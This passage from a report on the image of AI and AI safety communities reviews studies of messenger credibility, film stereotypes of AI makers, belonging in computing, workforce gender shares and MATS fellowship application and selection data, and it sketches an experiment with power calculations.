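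| What the text claimed | Credited to a scientist | Credited to a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content changed opinions by 20 to 30 points, while the speaker changed them by 2 at most. Bad news about the environment also lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for humanity by 10.5 points. The speaker made a statistically significant difference to only one of the many outcomes tested, the appeal of an AI-enabled fridge, and about one in twenty such tests can be expected to look significant by chance.

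This seems to contradict Hovland and Weiss, who found that a trusted source changed over three times as many opinions as a distrusted one. But they compared a physicist whom nearly the whole class trusted with a newspaper that almost nobody trusted. The difference in trust between a scientist and a journalist is much smaller, and in this experiment the journalists were reporting scientists' findings, so readers may have given the scientists credit for both versions. The experiment could also have missed a weak messenger effect, because with about 430 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.19 standard deviations or more between two groups.

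Brodeur and colleagues mention an earlier study of home heating that gives their finding some independent support. Four messengers who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness got the same results, while the content of the message mattered a lot. But heating and electricity use are familiar subjects, and people who can judge a claim for themselves have less need to rely on the speaker. Neither experiment covers human extinction, where claims are harder to judge.

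### Which scientists people prefer

Other experiments have tested how people judge messengers without presenting any message. Sonmez, Makarovs and Allum (2023), in *Public perception of scientists*, asked 1,005 American adults in March 2020 to imagine choosing a scientific adviser for their local government. Each person compared five pairs of invented scientists whose sex, race, field and workplace varied at random. Half the participants also saw each scientist's political party. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each trait adds to a person's appeal.

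The scientist's field mattered most. Participants were 16 to 31 percentage points more likely to choose a physicist, a medical scientist or an environmental scientist than an economist. They were 9 points more likely to choose a university scientist than a government scientist. Sex and race made very little difference overall, and the small differences favoured women and Black and Asian American scientists over white men.

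That is further evidence against Siebe Rozendal's suggestion on the EA Forum that AI risk advocates need messengers other than "nerdy white men". But the average combines opposite preferences. Among participants who weren't shown the scientists' political parties, Democrats were 8 points more likely to choose a woman and Republicans 6 points less likely. Changing the messenger could therefore gain one audience and lose some of another.

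People generally preferred politically independent scientists to partisan ones, though Republicans preferred Republican scientists. Democrats preferred university scientists, while Republicans preferred those in industry. When Sonmez and colleagues asked whether a scientist cared about the public's interests, scientists in industry fared worse. The Amsterdam students likewise rated an industry scientist as less moral.

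The Republican preference for industry is hard to reconcile with the conservatives in Engagious's focus groups, who were unmoved by the industry's own leaders. People may not regard a chief executive as a scientist, or the executives may have been unpersuasive because of what they were warning about. Sonmez and colleagues can't settle this, because their scientists made no claims and none of them worked on AI. Electing a scientific adviser was also an artificial task. Most importantly for a report on social culture, the profiles didn't describe how the scientists lived.

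### How a topic changes the speaker's image

The subject a speaker addresses can also damage their reputation. In the autumn of 2015, Vraga, Myers and colleagues showed 808 Americans part of a newspaper article by an invented scientist (*Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, 2018). Depending on the group, he warned about marijuana, climate change, flu or severe weather, and he recommended no policy.

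Readers thought he was more conservative when he warned about marijuana than when he warned about flu, by 0.46 points on a five-point scale. When he warned about climate change, they thought he was more liberal, by 0.25 points. His credibility, averaged over nine traits such as honesty and expertise, was 0.56 points lower for marijuana (about 0.4 standard deviations) and 0.33 points lower for climate change than for flu.

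The fairest comparisons are marijuana with flu and climate change with severe weather, because Vraga and colleagues introduced him as an expert in public health for the first two topics and in meteorology for the other two. He was rated a good deal less credible when he wrote about marijuana than about flu, but only 0.08 points less credible when he wrote about climate change than about severe weather. The credibility scale had a labelling error, which affected every group equally.

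Vraga and colleagues found that warning about marijuana made the scientist look more conservative, which raised his credibility among conservatives and lowered it among liberals. Across the whole sample, his apparent politics didn't explain his loss of credibility.

Warnings about AI may not have this partisan effect yet, since Walter and colleagues found that people's politics had little to do with how they rated AI scientists. But people across the political spectrum may think less of anyone who talks about human extinction. If they do, a risk advocate who isn't believed may have lost credibility by raising the subject, and replacing that advocate with someone more conventional would help only until the new speaker raised it too.

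### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared how people respond to the same warning about an AI catastrophe when it comes from a company chief, a professor, a former employee or an activist. None appears to have varied how the speaker lives, either. Polls suggest that university researchers would be worth including, since Americans in the Future of Life Institute survey trusted them most for guidance on AI safety.

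Those four speakers differ in pay, knowledge and motive, so a difference in results between them could have many causes. A cleaner experiment would describe one invented researcher in four ways, changing only her employer and her private life.

| Employer | Conventional life | Life associated with the AI safety community |
|---|---|---|
| University | Dr Ellis studies AI at a state university. She lives with her husband and children, sings in a choir and grows vegetables. | Dr Ellis studies AI at a state university. She lives in a group house with eight friends, writes fan fiction and has arranged to have her body frozen after death. |
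| AI company | Dr Ellis studies AI at a large technology company. She lives with her husband and children, sings in a choir and grows vegetables. | Dr Ellis studies AI at a large technology company. She lives in a group house with eight friends, writes fan fiction and has arranged to have her body frozen after death. |

The private details are all irrelevant to whether she is right about AI. The descriptions don't mention that her housemates share her opinions or that her income depends on them, because a careful reader could treat either as evidence of bias. A later version could add those facts to test how much of the loss in her credibility is reasonable.

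The description includes the scientist's employer as a comparison, because earlier experiments suggest that people trust industry scientists less to act in the public interest. If participants react to her employer but not to her private life, the lack of a cultural effect would be fairly convincing. If they react to neither, they may not have read the description closely.

All four groups would then read the same argument of about 300 words that companies could lose control of advanced AI systems. They would estimate the chance of a catastrophe and say whether they agreed with the 2023 extinction statement and supported compulsory safety tests. They would rate Dr Ellis for honesty, competence and likeability last, so that questions about her didn't influence their answers about AI. A fifth group would read no description and no argument, so that the researchers could tell whether an odd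 speaker only persuades people less than a conventional one or leaves them less worried than people who read nothing.

The researchers would also need a separate group to read the descriptions beforehand and confirm that the group-house version seems more unusual. They should ask the main participants the same questions again after four weeks, since Hovland and Weiss found that the advantage of a trusted source had disappeared by then.

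The number of participants depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does exist. For d = 0.1, the sum in brackets squared is 7.84, twice that is 15.68, and dividing by 0.01 gives 1,568. With less rounding, the answer is 1,570.

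| Difference to detect (standard deviations) | People in each group | Total for four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 25,120 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 1,572 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 700 |

A difference of 0.1 standard deviations is a sensible target. Hoes and Gilardi found a difference of about 0.2 when they compared five headlines about catastrophe with none, and changing details of the speaker's private life would probably have a smaller effect. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, 0.1 standard deviations is about five percentage points, which a campaign would notice. With the fifth group, the study would need 7,850 people, fewer than the 10,800 whom Hoes and Gilardi recruited. If a third of participants didn't return after four weeks, each group would have to start with 2,355 people.

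To estimate the overall effect of her private life, the researchers could combine the two conventional groups and compare them with the two unconventional ones, which would need only 785 people in each of the four groups. They would need 3,140 in each to learn whether an unconventional life hurts a company researcher 0.1 standard deviations more than it hurts a professor, because that is a difference between two differences and its estimate is noisier.

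The result would still apply only to people who had read one paragraph about a stranger. Odd details stand out more in a short description than in an interview or a news report, so the experiment could exaggerate their effect. It could also understate the effect of reading about "doomers" for years.

The design would be hard to use on the people whose opinion of the AI safety community may matter most, such as legislative aides and doctoral students in AI, because nobody could recruit 6,280 of them. The method of Sonmez and colleagues would suit these groups better, since it collected 10,050 ratings of invented scientists from 1,005 participants. But participants who compare speakers side by side can see exactly which details the researchers are changing.

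## Film portrayals, stereotypes and the feeling of belonging

A graduate can stay out of AI without disliking or distrusting anyone in it because they think the work is for a different sort of person. Psychologists study this as a lack of belonging, where belonging means feeling that people like you fit in a field or workplace. Films could have this effect if viewers got their idea of AI researchers from them, compared themselves with it and chose another career. Researchers have studied most of these steps separately, and the best experiments are about computing in general.

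### AI scientists on screen

Cave, Dihal and colleagues (2023) give the fullest count of AI researchers in films in *Who Makes AI?* They collected 1,413 films that had earned a lot of money or won prizes, and picked out 142 from 1920 to 2020 that featured AI. They identified 116 makers of AI in 86 of these films, and only nine of the makers (8%) were female.

The count of "AI scientists" includes corporations and characters who aren't human. The 107 male makers are 88 men, ten male characters that are robots, aliens, animals or AI systems, and nine corporations led by men. The nine female makers include an alien from *Transformers* and an emoji who runs a company. Counting only humans barely changes the female share, since 7 of the 95 were women. The earliest of these women was Frau Farbissina, in the 1997 comedy *Austin Powers*. Cave and colleagues contrast their figure of 8% female makers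 with the 22% of AI professionals who are women, but the 22% is recent and some of the films are nearly a century old.

The recurring character is a lone male genius. Cave and colleagues classed 38 of the makers as geniuses, 37 of them male. Tony Stark, the hero of *Iron Man*, designs a circuit board at four, graduates from MIT at 17 and later works out time travel in a night. Nathan Bateman in *Ex Machina* founded a search-engine company and builds and abuses female robots in a house that visitors can reach only by helicopter. In *Transcendence*, Evelyn Caster has a doctorate in the same field as her husband, but an admirer seeking Dr Caster's autograph ignores her and asks her husband.

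About 35% of the male makers were portrayed as geniuses, compared with one of the nine female makers. At the male rate, about three of the nine women would have been geniuses, so the difference could easily be chance. The more reliable finding is that films have hardly any female AI scientists.

Counting characters can't show that the films affected viewers. Cave and colleagues say only that the genius image "may discourage women's career aspirations", but the headline of the University of Cambridge's *Cinema has helped 'entrench' gender inequality in AI* presents the effect as established. Their evidence for an effect comes from other people's research, including a survey in which 63% of women working in science and technology called Dana Scully, the scientist in *The X-Files*, a role model. That figure covers only women already working in those fields, many of whom might have entered them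 without Scully.

Films may also show more of the machines than of the people who build them. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought science fiction had the most influence on the public's idea of AI, but also mentioned its "invisible programmers". That fits the Cambridge count, in which 56 of the 142 films had no identifiable maker of the AI. Cave suggests that some real executives fill this gap themselves, and says that Elon Musk deliberately cultivated a "genius" persona modelled on characters such as Iron Man.

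### A room with a *Star Trek* poster

In *Ambient Belonging*, Cheryan, Plaut and colleagues (2009) tested how an existing stereotype affects people. They asked students what they would expect to find in a stereotypical computer scientist's office, then furnished a small classroom in Stanford's computer science building in two ways. On some days it contained a *Star Trek* poster, comics, video game boxes, soda cans, junk food and computer parts. On others it had a nature poster, art, water bottles, healthy snacks and coffee mugs.

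Students came in one at a time for what they thought was a study of careers. The experimenter told them to ignore the objects in the room, left them alone for about a minute and returned with a questionnaire. Afterwards, none of them suspected that the objects were part of the study.

The analysis covered 39 students, 22 of them women, and none was majoring in computer science. On a standardised scale of interest in the subject, women averaged −0.55 in the stereotypical room and 0.52 in the other. Men averaged 0.22 in the stereotypical room and −0.04 in the other, which was not a significant difference. The published figures imply that the women in the two rooms differed by about 1.4 standard deviations, about seven times the effect Hoes and Gilardi found from five headlines about AI catastrophe. That is a remarkably large difference for a change of posters and snacks, though the two studies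 measured different outcomes.

The experiment was too small for that number to be reliable. With about 11 women in each room, it could reliably detect only differences of about 1.2 standard deviations or more, and small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate it. The women also rated the two rooms as almost equally "geeky" (4.25 and 4.30 out of 7), while the men saw a large difference (5.63 and 3.56). Cheryan and colleagues suspected that the women understood the word differently and stopped using the word in their later studies.

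They also compared the results with answers from 62 students who had not been in either room. The women in this group rated how much they had considered majoring in computer science at an average of 1.70 out of 7. Women in the stereotypical room gave a similar average rating of 1.17, but those in the neutral room averaged 3.40. So the *Star Trek* room may not have made women any less interested than they already were. They seem to have expected computer science to look like that room, and to have become more interested when it didn't.

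In three further studies, students imagined choosing between two employers that offered the same pay, hours and tasks and differed only in the objects on display.

| Participants | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 34 women | Two all-female teams at one company | 27 of the 33 who chose preferred the team without the stereotypical objects |
| 62 women, 23 men | Two companies with equal numbers of men and women | 6.5% of women and 34.8% of men chose the stereotypical company |
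| 72 women, 24 men | Two web design companies with equal numbers of men and women | Women rated their interest in the stereotypical company 3.26 out of 7 and in the other 5.37; men gave 4.96 and 3.54 |

In the study of all-female teams, the women rated the team with the science fiction and video games 5.15 out of 7 for masculinity, even though they knew it had no men. In all three studies, the more masculine a woman found the stereotypical workplace, the less she wanted to join it. Cheryan and colleagues attribute this to women expecting not to belong in a workplace they saw as masculine.

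Lack of interest could also come first, because someone who doesn't want a job may then say she wouldn't fit in. In the all-female study, the data fitted both explanations about equally well. Those from the two larger studies fitted better with belonging as the cause, but this kind of analysis can't show which came first when people answer all the questions in one sitting.

### Classrooms and school pupils

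In *Computing Whether She Belongs*, Master, Cheryan and Meltzoff (2016) tested the same idea on American high-school pupils. In their first experiment, 165 pupils at two schools looked at photographs of two classrooms, one with the stereotypical objects and one without. The introductory computer science course would have the same content, homework and teacher in both classrooms, and half of the class would be girls.

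Girls rated their interest in the course at 2.80 out of 7 in the stereotypical classroom and 3.69 in the neutral one, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. Boys' ratings were 3.69 and 3.73. Before seeing any photographs, the girls had averaged 2.91, so again the neutral room raised their interest and the stereotypical room barely changed it. The share of girls with a rating above the midpoint rose from 13% to 35%, which left about two-thirds at or below it.

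Because the pupils compared the two rooms side by side, they could easily have guessed what the researchers were interested in. The second experiment avoided this problem by giving each of 104 pupils a written description of just one classroom. Girls who read about the neutral room gave an average of 2.93, compared with 2.10 for the stereotypical one. This effect was larger, at 0.61 standard deviations, but was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.08).

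The analysis included only 41 girls, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. Detecting an effect as small as 0.36 with this design would take about 120 girls for each description. The result also depended on the teacher. With a male teacher, girls felt that they belonged much less than boys did in the stereotypical classroom and about as much in the neutral one. With a female teacher, the objects made no significant difference to that gap. These subgroups were very small, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the result for all-female teams, where the objects seemed to matter without any men present.

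A larger set of experiments supports the role of belonging. Master, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Causes and consequences of stereotypes*, studied 1,053 middle-school pupils and registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which makes it harder to select a favourable result afterwards. The stereotype that girls are less interested in computing than boys reduced girls' motivation to enrol, partly by making them feel they wouldn't belong. Pupils also took a shortage of girls in a class as evidence for the stereotype. Telling girls that other girls were interested raised their motivation.

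These experiments changed what pupils believed about other girls, so they don't replicate the Stanford classroom study. Cheryan co-authored all three papers, and a successful replication by an unconnected laboratory would be stronger evidence than another by the same group. The outcome in all three papers was what young people said they would like to do, and a pupil who reports more interest after looking at a photograph may still not sign up for the course.

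### Fields that prize brilliance

The genius in the films may discourage people for a different reason. Leslie, Cimpian and colleagues (2015) surveyed American academics in 30 disciplines and found that women earned a smaller share of doctorates in fields whose members thought success required innate brilliance. They argued that women are underrepresented in those fields because people stereotype them as lacking such brilliance.

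The economists Ginther and Kahn (2015), in *Comment on “Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines”*, suspected that the real difference between fields was mathematics. They obtained average scores on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American graduate school admissions test, for 28 of the 30 fields. The share of women correlated more closely with a field's maths score (−0.79) than with how strongly people in the field believed that success requires brilliance (−0.58).

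They then put both into a regression, which estimates the contribution of each factor with the others held constant. Before they added test scores, fields one standard deviation higher in belief in brilliance had a share of women about half a standard deviation lower (−0.51). After they added the maths score, the verbal score and the ratio of the two, the estimate shrank to −0.16 and was no longer statistically significant. When they gave more weight to fields with more survey respondents, it was −0.03.

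In their *Response to Comment*, Cimpian and Leslie replied that this regression suffered from collinearity, meaning that some of its factors nearly duplicated each other, so the calculation couldn't separate their effects. A ratio of two scores, for example, adds little to the scores themselves. They reported that the collinearity was more than 100 times the recommended limit, and that belief in brilliance still predicted the share of women in analyses without this problem.

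Ginther and Kahn's own results support the complaint. In their weighted regression the ratio has a coefficient of −17, which would mean that a rise of one standard deviation in the ratio lowers the share of women by 17 standard deviations, more than any real set of fields could vary. When they left out the ratio, the estimate for brilliance was −0.32, compared with −0.55 in the weighted regression without test scores. The −0.32 estimate wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13), but with only 28 fields a moderate effect could easily fail to reach significance. The link is probably weaker than Leslie and colleagues first reported, but it isn't necessarily zero.

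The two explanations are especially hard to separate in computer science, the subject closest to AI. Applicants there averaged 158 on the maths test and 148 on the verbal test, one of the widest gaps in the data, so these figures can't distinguish women put off by the maths from women put off by talk of genius. Experiments are better at separating the two explanations. One set from 2018 by Lin Bian, Leslie and others, cited by Cave and colleagues, found that messages about the need for brilliance lowered women's interest in a field.

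The stereotypes of the genius and the *Star Trek* fan may also raise different doubts. According to *Sources of Male and Female Students' Belonging Uncertainty in the Computer Sciences*, students who are unsure whether they belong worry about both their social connections and their academic ability. New posters might persuade a student that she would make friends in an AI laboratory, but they would do little to reassure one who thinks everyone else there was a child prodigy.

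### What carries over to AI

These experiments matter for AI partly because most of its technical recruits come from computing. Cheryan and colleagues point out that skipping one early course can rule out a technical degree later. A girl who avoids computer science at 15 because of its image is therefore less likely to apply to an AI company at 25, even if she likes what she has heard about AI.

The stereotype associated with AI companies differs from the one in the experiments, which is a socially awkward man who is obsessed with computers and likes science fiction. The "tech bro" is a confident, well-connected man who talks about money and boasts of working through the weekend. John Gerzema of The Harris Poll had this image in mind when he spoke of a "broligarchy". Someone who would feel at home among the comics might hate working for a man like that. The Stanford classroom findings concern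 the first stereotype, so they are not evidence that "tech bros" drive women away from AI.

Long hours make the effect of a founder's image harder to test. A founder who says his staff work 80 hours a week tells applicants both what the staff are like and what the job would involve. A parent of small children may turn the job down because of the hours, however much they like the staff. To isolate the effect of the founder's image, a researcher would have to offer people the same job with the same hours and vary only how he presents himself, as Cheryan and colleagues varied only the objects in their imaginary companies.

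Those studies also held pay equal, which left out one of AI's main attractions. When two jobs offer the same pay and work, a poster can decide between them. Leading AI companies pay far more than most employers, and a graduate may accept a workplace full of *Star Trek* posters in return for the higher salary. The image of computing probably affects real decisions about AI jobs less than it affected choices in the experiments, and matters most where pay is ordinary, as in universities and small non-profits.

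AI is also more famous than computer science was in 2009. When those students pictured a computer scientist, they probably imagined a type of person. A student who thinks of AI now may picture Sam Altman or Elon Musk, whom about 70% of young Americans in the CNBC poll didn't trust to act responsibly on AI. A well-known face could make the image more off-putting. It could also make the image easier to dismiss, because most students don't expect to work with Musk.

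Daily use could also weaken the stereotype, since a pupil who does her homework with a chatbot has her own reasons for finding AI interesting or dull. But she learns little about the chatbot's makers by using it, and Morning Consult found that many adults have no opinion even of OpenAI.

The experiments may fit the AI safety community better than they fit the companies. Many of its members came to the subject through LessWrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, and a newcomer would find surroundings much closer to the Stanford classroom than to a founder's penthouse. This is only an analogy, because none of the studies examined the community itself or places like its Berkeley group houses. The studies also compared women with men, so they don't show whether the theory applies to other people whose idea of themselves clashes with the surroundings, such as religious or conservative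 students, though it should.

### Whom the image attracts

The objects that deterred some people appealed to others. In the first school experiment, 50 of the 73 girls in the analysis chose the neutral classroom over the stereotypical one, as did 35 of the 73 boys. If the school had run both courses with the pupils who chose them, the neutral course would have had 85 pupils, 59% of them girls, and the stereotypical course would have had 61, 38% of them girls. But the pupils had to pick one of the two, and many would have taken neither.

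Girls who said they fitted the image of a computer scientist were more interested in the course in the stereotypical classroom (a correlation of 0.27), but fit was almost unrelated to interest in the neutral one (0.04). A field that relies on its image to recruit may therefore get people who already resemble its members. This helps a small community, because recruits who share tastes make friends easily and may stay longer. But it also gives outsiders a reason to think that the members agree because they are alike.

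It is less clear whether a field that changed its image would lose its enthusiasts. In the University of Washington's *Of girls and geeks* (2009), Cheryan suggested that the stereotype may keep many men out too, and asked film-makers to show computer scientists as "typical people, not only computer geeks". Her results for men were inconsistent. The Stanford classroom made no difference to them, the men in the second job study preferred the neutral company, and those in the third preferred the stereotypical one. When Cheryan and colleagues repeated the third study with 55 people and varied the order of the companies, men had no preference.

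The researchers also excluded computer science majors from the experiments because they wanted to know how to recruit people who weren't already in the field. This left out the students most likely to love the *Star Trek* poster, so the results can't show how many of them would have minded its removal.

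## Figures on who applies, enters and stays

A pupil who tells a psychologist that a classroom would put her off may still take the course, so it helps to count who ends up in the field. Women are a minority of AI workers almost everywhere, and the best-known AI safety programme rejects most of its applicants. These counts are much weaker evidence of whether anyone avoided the field because of the people already in it.

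### Women in the AI workforce

The largest count comes from *AI's Missing Link* (2024), by the European think tank Interface. Its researchers searched 659 million professional profiles that the company Revelio Labs had compiled from public sources, and found nearly 1.6 million people who had AI skills or had held a job with an AI title. Women made up 22% of them overall, about 29% at entry level and under 15% among senior executives.

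Revelio guessed each person's gender from their first name, which is not always accurate. The definition of an AI worker is also broad. About 63% of the 1.6 million qualified through their skills alone, so someone who once listed "machine learning" on a profile counts as much as a researcher at Google DeepMind. The companies whose culture people complain about employ a tiny part of the workforce that the 22% describes.

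The share of women in AI is above 40% in Latvia and Finland but about 20% in Germany. Interface partly credits the high shares in Eastern Europe to the Soviet Union, which encouraged women to go into science. Sam Altman and Elon Musk are famous in both Latvia and Germany, so their image can't easily explain the gap. But Revelio's profiles cover only about a quarter of Germany's labour force, compared with 94% of America's, so some of the difference may come from who has a public profile.

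Newer figures are more encouraging. The World Economic Forum (2025) reports that women were 23.5% of people listing AI engineering skills on LinkedIn in 2018 and 29.4% in 2025, and that the gender gap narrowed in 74 of 75 countries. This doesn't necessarily mean that more women got AI jobs, because anyone can list a skill and AI skills have become useful in many occupations. Still, the share rose while AI's leaders became famous and, later, widely distrusted, so if their image put women off, other factors more than offset it.

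Figures on race are older and cover whole companies rather than AI teams. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that fewer than 5% of employees at Microsoft, Google and Facebook were Black between 2018 and 2020. Amazon's corporate workforce in 2020 was 7.2% Black and 7.5% Latino. The researchers complain that companies often publish such data only under pressure, and that American companies are now abandoning their diversity programmes, which makes current figures even harder to find.

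### Where the shortage begins

Comparing women's share at successive stages gives a rough idea of where they drop out. Interface reports that women make up 35% of students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM).

| Stage | Women (%) | Women per 100 men |
|---|---|---|
| STEM students | 35 | 54 |
| Entry-level AI workers | 29 | 41 |
| All AI workers | 22 | 28 |
| Senior AI executives | under 15 | under 18 |

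If AI companies recruited evenly from all STEM students, women would be about 76% as likely as men to move into AI (41 divided by 54). The drop between entry level and senior executive is bigger, with less than half as many women per 100 men among senior executives as at entry level.

However, STEM includes subjects such as biology, while AI recruits mainly from computing, where Interface notes that women's share is lower. The result depends heavily on how much lower. If women are 29% of computing graduates, they are as likely as men to go from a computing degree to an AI job. If they are 25%, they are about 23% more likely than men to do so. In either case, most of the early loss happens before university, when teenagers choose their subjects, the choice the classroom experiments tried to influence.

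The later drop could reflect past recruitment rather than women leaving. Most senior executives started work many years ago, and if women were only 15% of recruits then, the table would look the same even if none had left. Separating the two explanations would require following the same people through their careers.

Evidence from Europe suggests that women's share of technology jobs depends on more than how many of them earn STEM degrees. McKinsey's *Women in tech and AI in Europe* finds that women's graduation rates in STEM rose between 2022 and 2025 while their share of technology jobs fell. Countries where women earned a larger share of STEM degrees did not have more women in the technology workforce. A bad reputation for the field could cause this, but so could hiring freezes or layoffs in the technology jobs women are more likely to hold.

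The sex ratio itself may also deter applicants. HR Dive describes University of Tennessee research that found women are less likely to apply to a company where men far outnumber them, because they worry about being singled out, marginalised or mistreated. A company could therefore stay mostly male for years after its managers improved their behaviour.

Less is known about what students intend to do. Electronic Specifier's *What price do we pay if women aren't helping to build AI?* reports that women accounted for 36% of AI enrolments on the online course site Coursera in 2025, up from 32% in 2024. People can take these courses to keep their current jobs, so enrolment is poor evidence that they want to work for an AI company. It would be more useful to ask final-year computing students whether they would accept the same job, at the same salary, from OpenAI and from a bank.

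### Who thinks about leaving

Abdulsalam and colleagues, who belong to groups such as Women in Machine Learning and Black in AI, came closer to asking about culture. Between November 2023 and March 2024, they surveyed people working in AI at universities and companies. The 796 people who completed the survey answered questions about belonging, pay, misconduct and microaggressions (small, often unintended slights against members of a minority).

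Most respondents were satisfied with their workplace overall, but 19.1% had thought about leaving their employer over diversity, equity and inclusion at least several times a year, and 65.7% never had. The published percentages imply that about 15% of men and 21% of everyone else had thought about it that often, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). Disabled respondents thought about leaving significantly more often than others, and 46% of them did not feel comfortable discussing their physical or cognitive difficulties with their employer.

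Women made up 61% of the survey's respondents, compared with about 22% of the field, because the researchers recruited heavily through groups they belonged to and at one conference. People who care about discrimination were also probably more likely to answer. On the other hand, the survey was open only to people with a current or recent employer, so it missed anybody who had left AI more than a year earlier. Respondents who wanted to leave their employer also did not necessarily want to leave the field, since a researcher could move from Google to Apple.

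Girls Who Code's *Navigating the Tech Workforce in the Age of AI* states that half of women in technology roles leave them by the age of 35 and that women are 45% more likely than men to leave the industry. The first figure comes from a 2020 report and the second from a 2017 article, so neither can reflect the AI boom. The charity's own research, which the MetLife Foundation supported, consisted of focus groups with 50 former participants in its programmes in 2023 and 2024 and did not measure how many people left.

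The focus groups are more useful for explaining why somebody might leave or stay. Several women said they had started looking for another job because they were harassed or treated as outsiders. One said she probably wouldn't want to stay nearly as much if she hadn't seen a few women in leadership. But participants had become reluctant to quit "bad" jobs because new ones were hard to find, so in a weak job market a company could have low attrition even if its staff were unhappy.

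### Applications to AI safety programmes

The AI safety community has better records of who applies, enters and stays than the industry does, thanks mostly to MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. MATS originally stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security.

Transformer reported that applications to MATS had risen roughly twentyfold in three years and that its admission rate was nearly as competitive as Harvard's. The article gives no application counts, but other figures imply a similar rise. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, a member of the MATS team gave an acceptance rate of 33% for summer 2022 and 4.3% for summer 2025. MATS's *Summer 2022* and *Summer 2025* pages list 31 and 98 fellows respectively. Together, these figures imply about 94 applicants in 2022 and 2,280 in 2025,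 a 24-fold rise.

The growth looks steeper than it was because it is measured from summer 2022, the first round with open applications. By summer 2023, MATS already had 461 applicants and accepted 69 (15%). The number of applicants rose about fivefold over the next two years. The figure of 2,280 also includes everyone who filled in the first form, many of whom did not finish the application. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts only completed applications.

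| Intake | Completed applications |
|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 |

The number of applicants rose by 52% between the summers of 2025 and 2026. According to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, which leaves roughly 1,630 newcomers.

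MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that 804 of 2,203 applicants reached the last stage, where mentors choose among them, and 126 received offers (5.7% of all applicants). At that acceptance rate, MATS could fill its places even if its reputation drove away thousands of people, so any harm would show up in who applied.

The AI safety field is still small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts about 620 people working full time on technical AI safety in 2025, compared with the 484 a 2022 model predicted. Interface's looser count of AI workers is about 2,500 times as large. Companies also train newcomers, and Anthropic says more than 200 people have taken part in its safety fellowship since early 2025.

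### Who applies to MATS, and who gets in

If the AI safety community puts women off more than the rest of AI does, women should make up a smaller share of its applicants than of the AI workforce. MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* gives the numbers for four intakes. The first column below is calculated from those numbers, and the other two show how many applicants met the mentors' standard.

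| Intake | Women among applicants who gave a gender (%) | Men who met the standard (%) | Women who met the standard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 24 | 8.2 | 11.1 |
| Summer 2025 | 27 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Winter 2026 | 29 | 9.3 | 10.2 |
| Summer 2026 | 31 | 8.3 | 7.0 |

Women's share of applicants grew at every intake and is now slightly above their share of entry-level AI workers in Interface's data. Over the four intakes, 8.2% of men and 7.8% of women met the standard, so mentors do not seem to have favoured either, and the shortage of women arises before anyone reads an application. These figures leave out many people, including about 840 of the 2,210 applicants in summer 2026, and the balance of men and women may be different among the missing applicants.

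MATS found its data on race too patchy to draw many conclusions from, and the comparisons of successive intakes do not cover applicants' countries. The education figures are also hard to interpret. MATS writes that its applicants are becoming less formally qualified, but its table shows that the share with a doctoral education rose from 20% in summer 2024 to 28% in winter 2026. The recorded share then fell to 8% in summer 2026, but the categories for that intake add up to only 75%, compared with nearly 100% previously, so MATS probably failed to classify many of the doctoral applicants.

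Selection also affects what kind of people enter. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes a 0-to-100 score for how closely an applicant's ranking of AI risks matched a reference order. MATS (2026), in a summary of 31 analyses of its own selection process, calls the score cheap and effective and recommends keeping it. It also reports that a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation predicted selection better than other references.

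Outsiders have reason to discount the community's warnings if it admits only people who already agree with it, and MATS gives applicants marks for agreement. But the score is only one of several things that MATS considers, and it is reasonable to check that applicants understand the field they want to work in. Those with good references may simply be better researchers.

### What else changed at the same time

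Pay changed as well as reputation while these numbers were rising. Transformer puts the average doctoral stipend in computer science at about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. MATS has also become more attractive. It offers its autumn 2026 fellows $5,000 a month plus housing and meals, and now runs three intakes a year.

Immigration rules can change the make-up of a workforce even if nobody's opinion of AI changes. About 95% of Luxembourg's AI workers have foreign degrees, according to Interface. More of the EU's foreign AI workers come from India than from any other country, but India ranks fourth as a source of women, so a visa rule that favoured Indian engineers could lower the share of women.

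A growing belief that AI matters could also hide the effects of a bad reputation on applications. Someone who thinks AI may cause a catastrophe has a strong reason to apply to MATS, even if they find the people who run it odd. News that makes the industry look reckless may therefore increase applications to safety programmes.

Growth in applications doesn't measure how many people were put off applying. The number of women applying to MATS more than tripled between winter 2024–25 and summer 2026, when 430 applied. If about 573 women would have applied that summer but the community's image kept a quarter of them away, MATS would have recorded the same 430 applicants and the same growth.

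Some insiders believe that the AI safety community is losing some kinds of people even as it grows. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post by someone who helps run MATS, argues that the community gives researchers and prolific writers more status than people who start organisations, and that would-be founders leave as a result. The author admits that the post is largely "hot takes" and that, as a founder, they have an interest in the conclusion.

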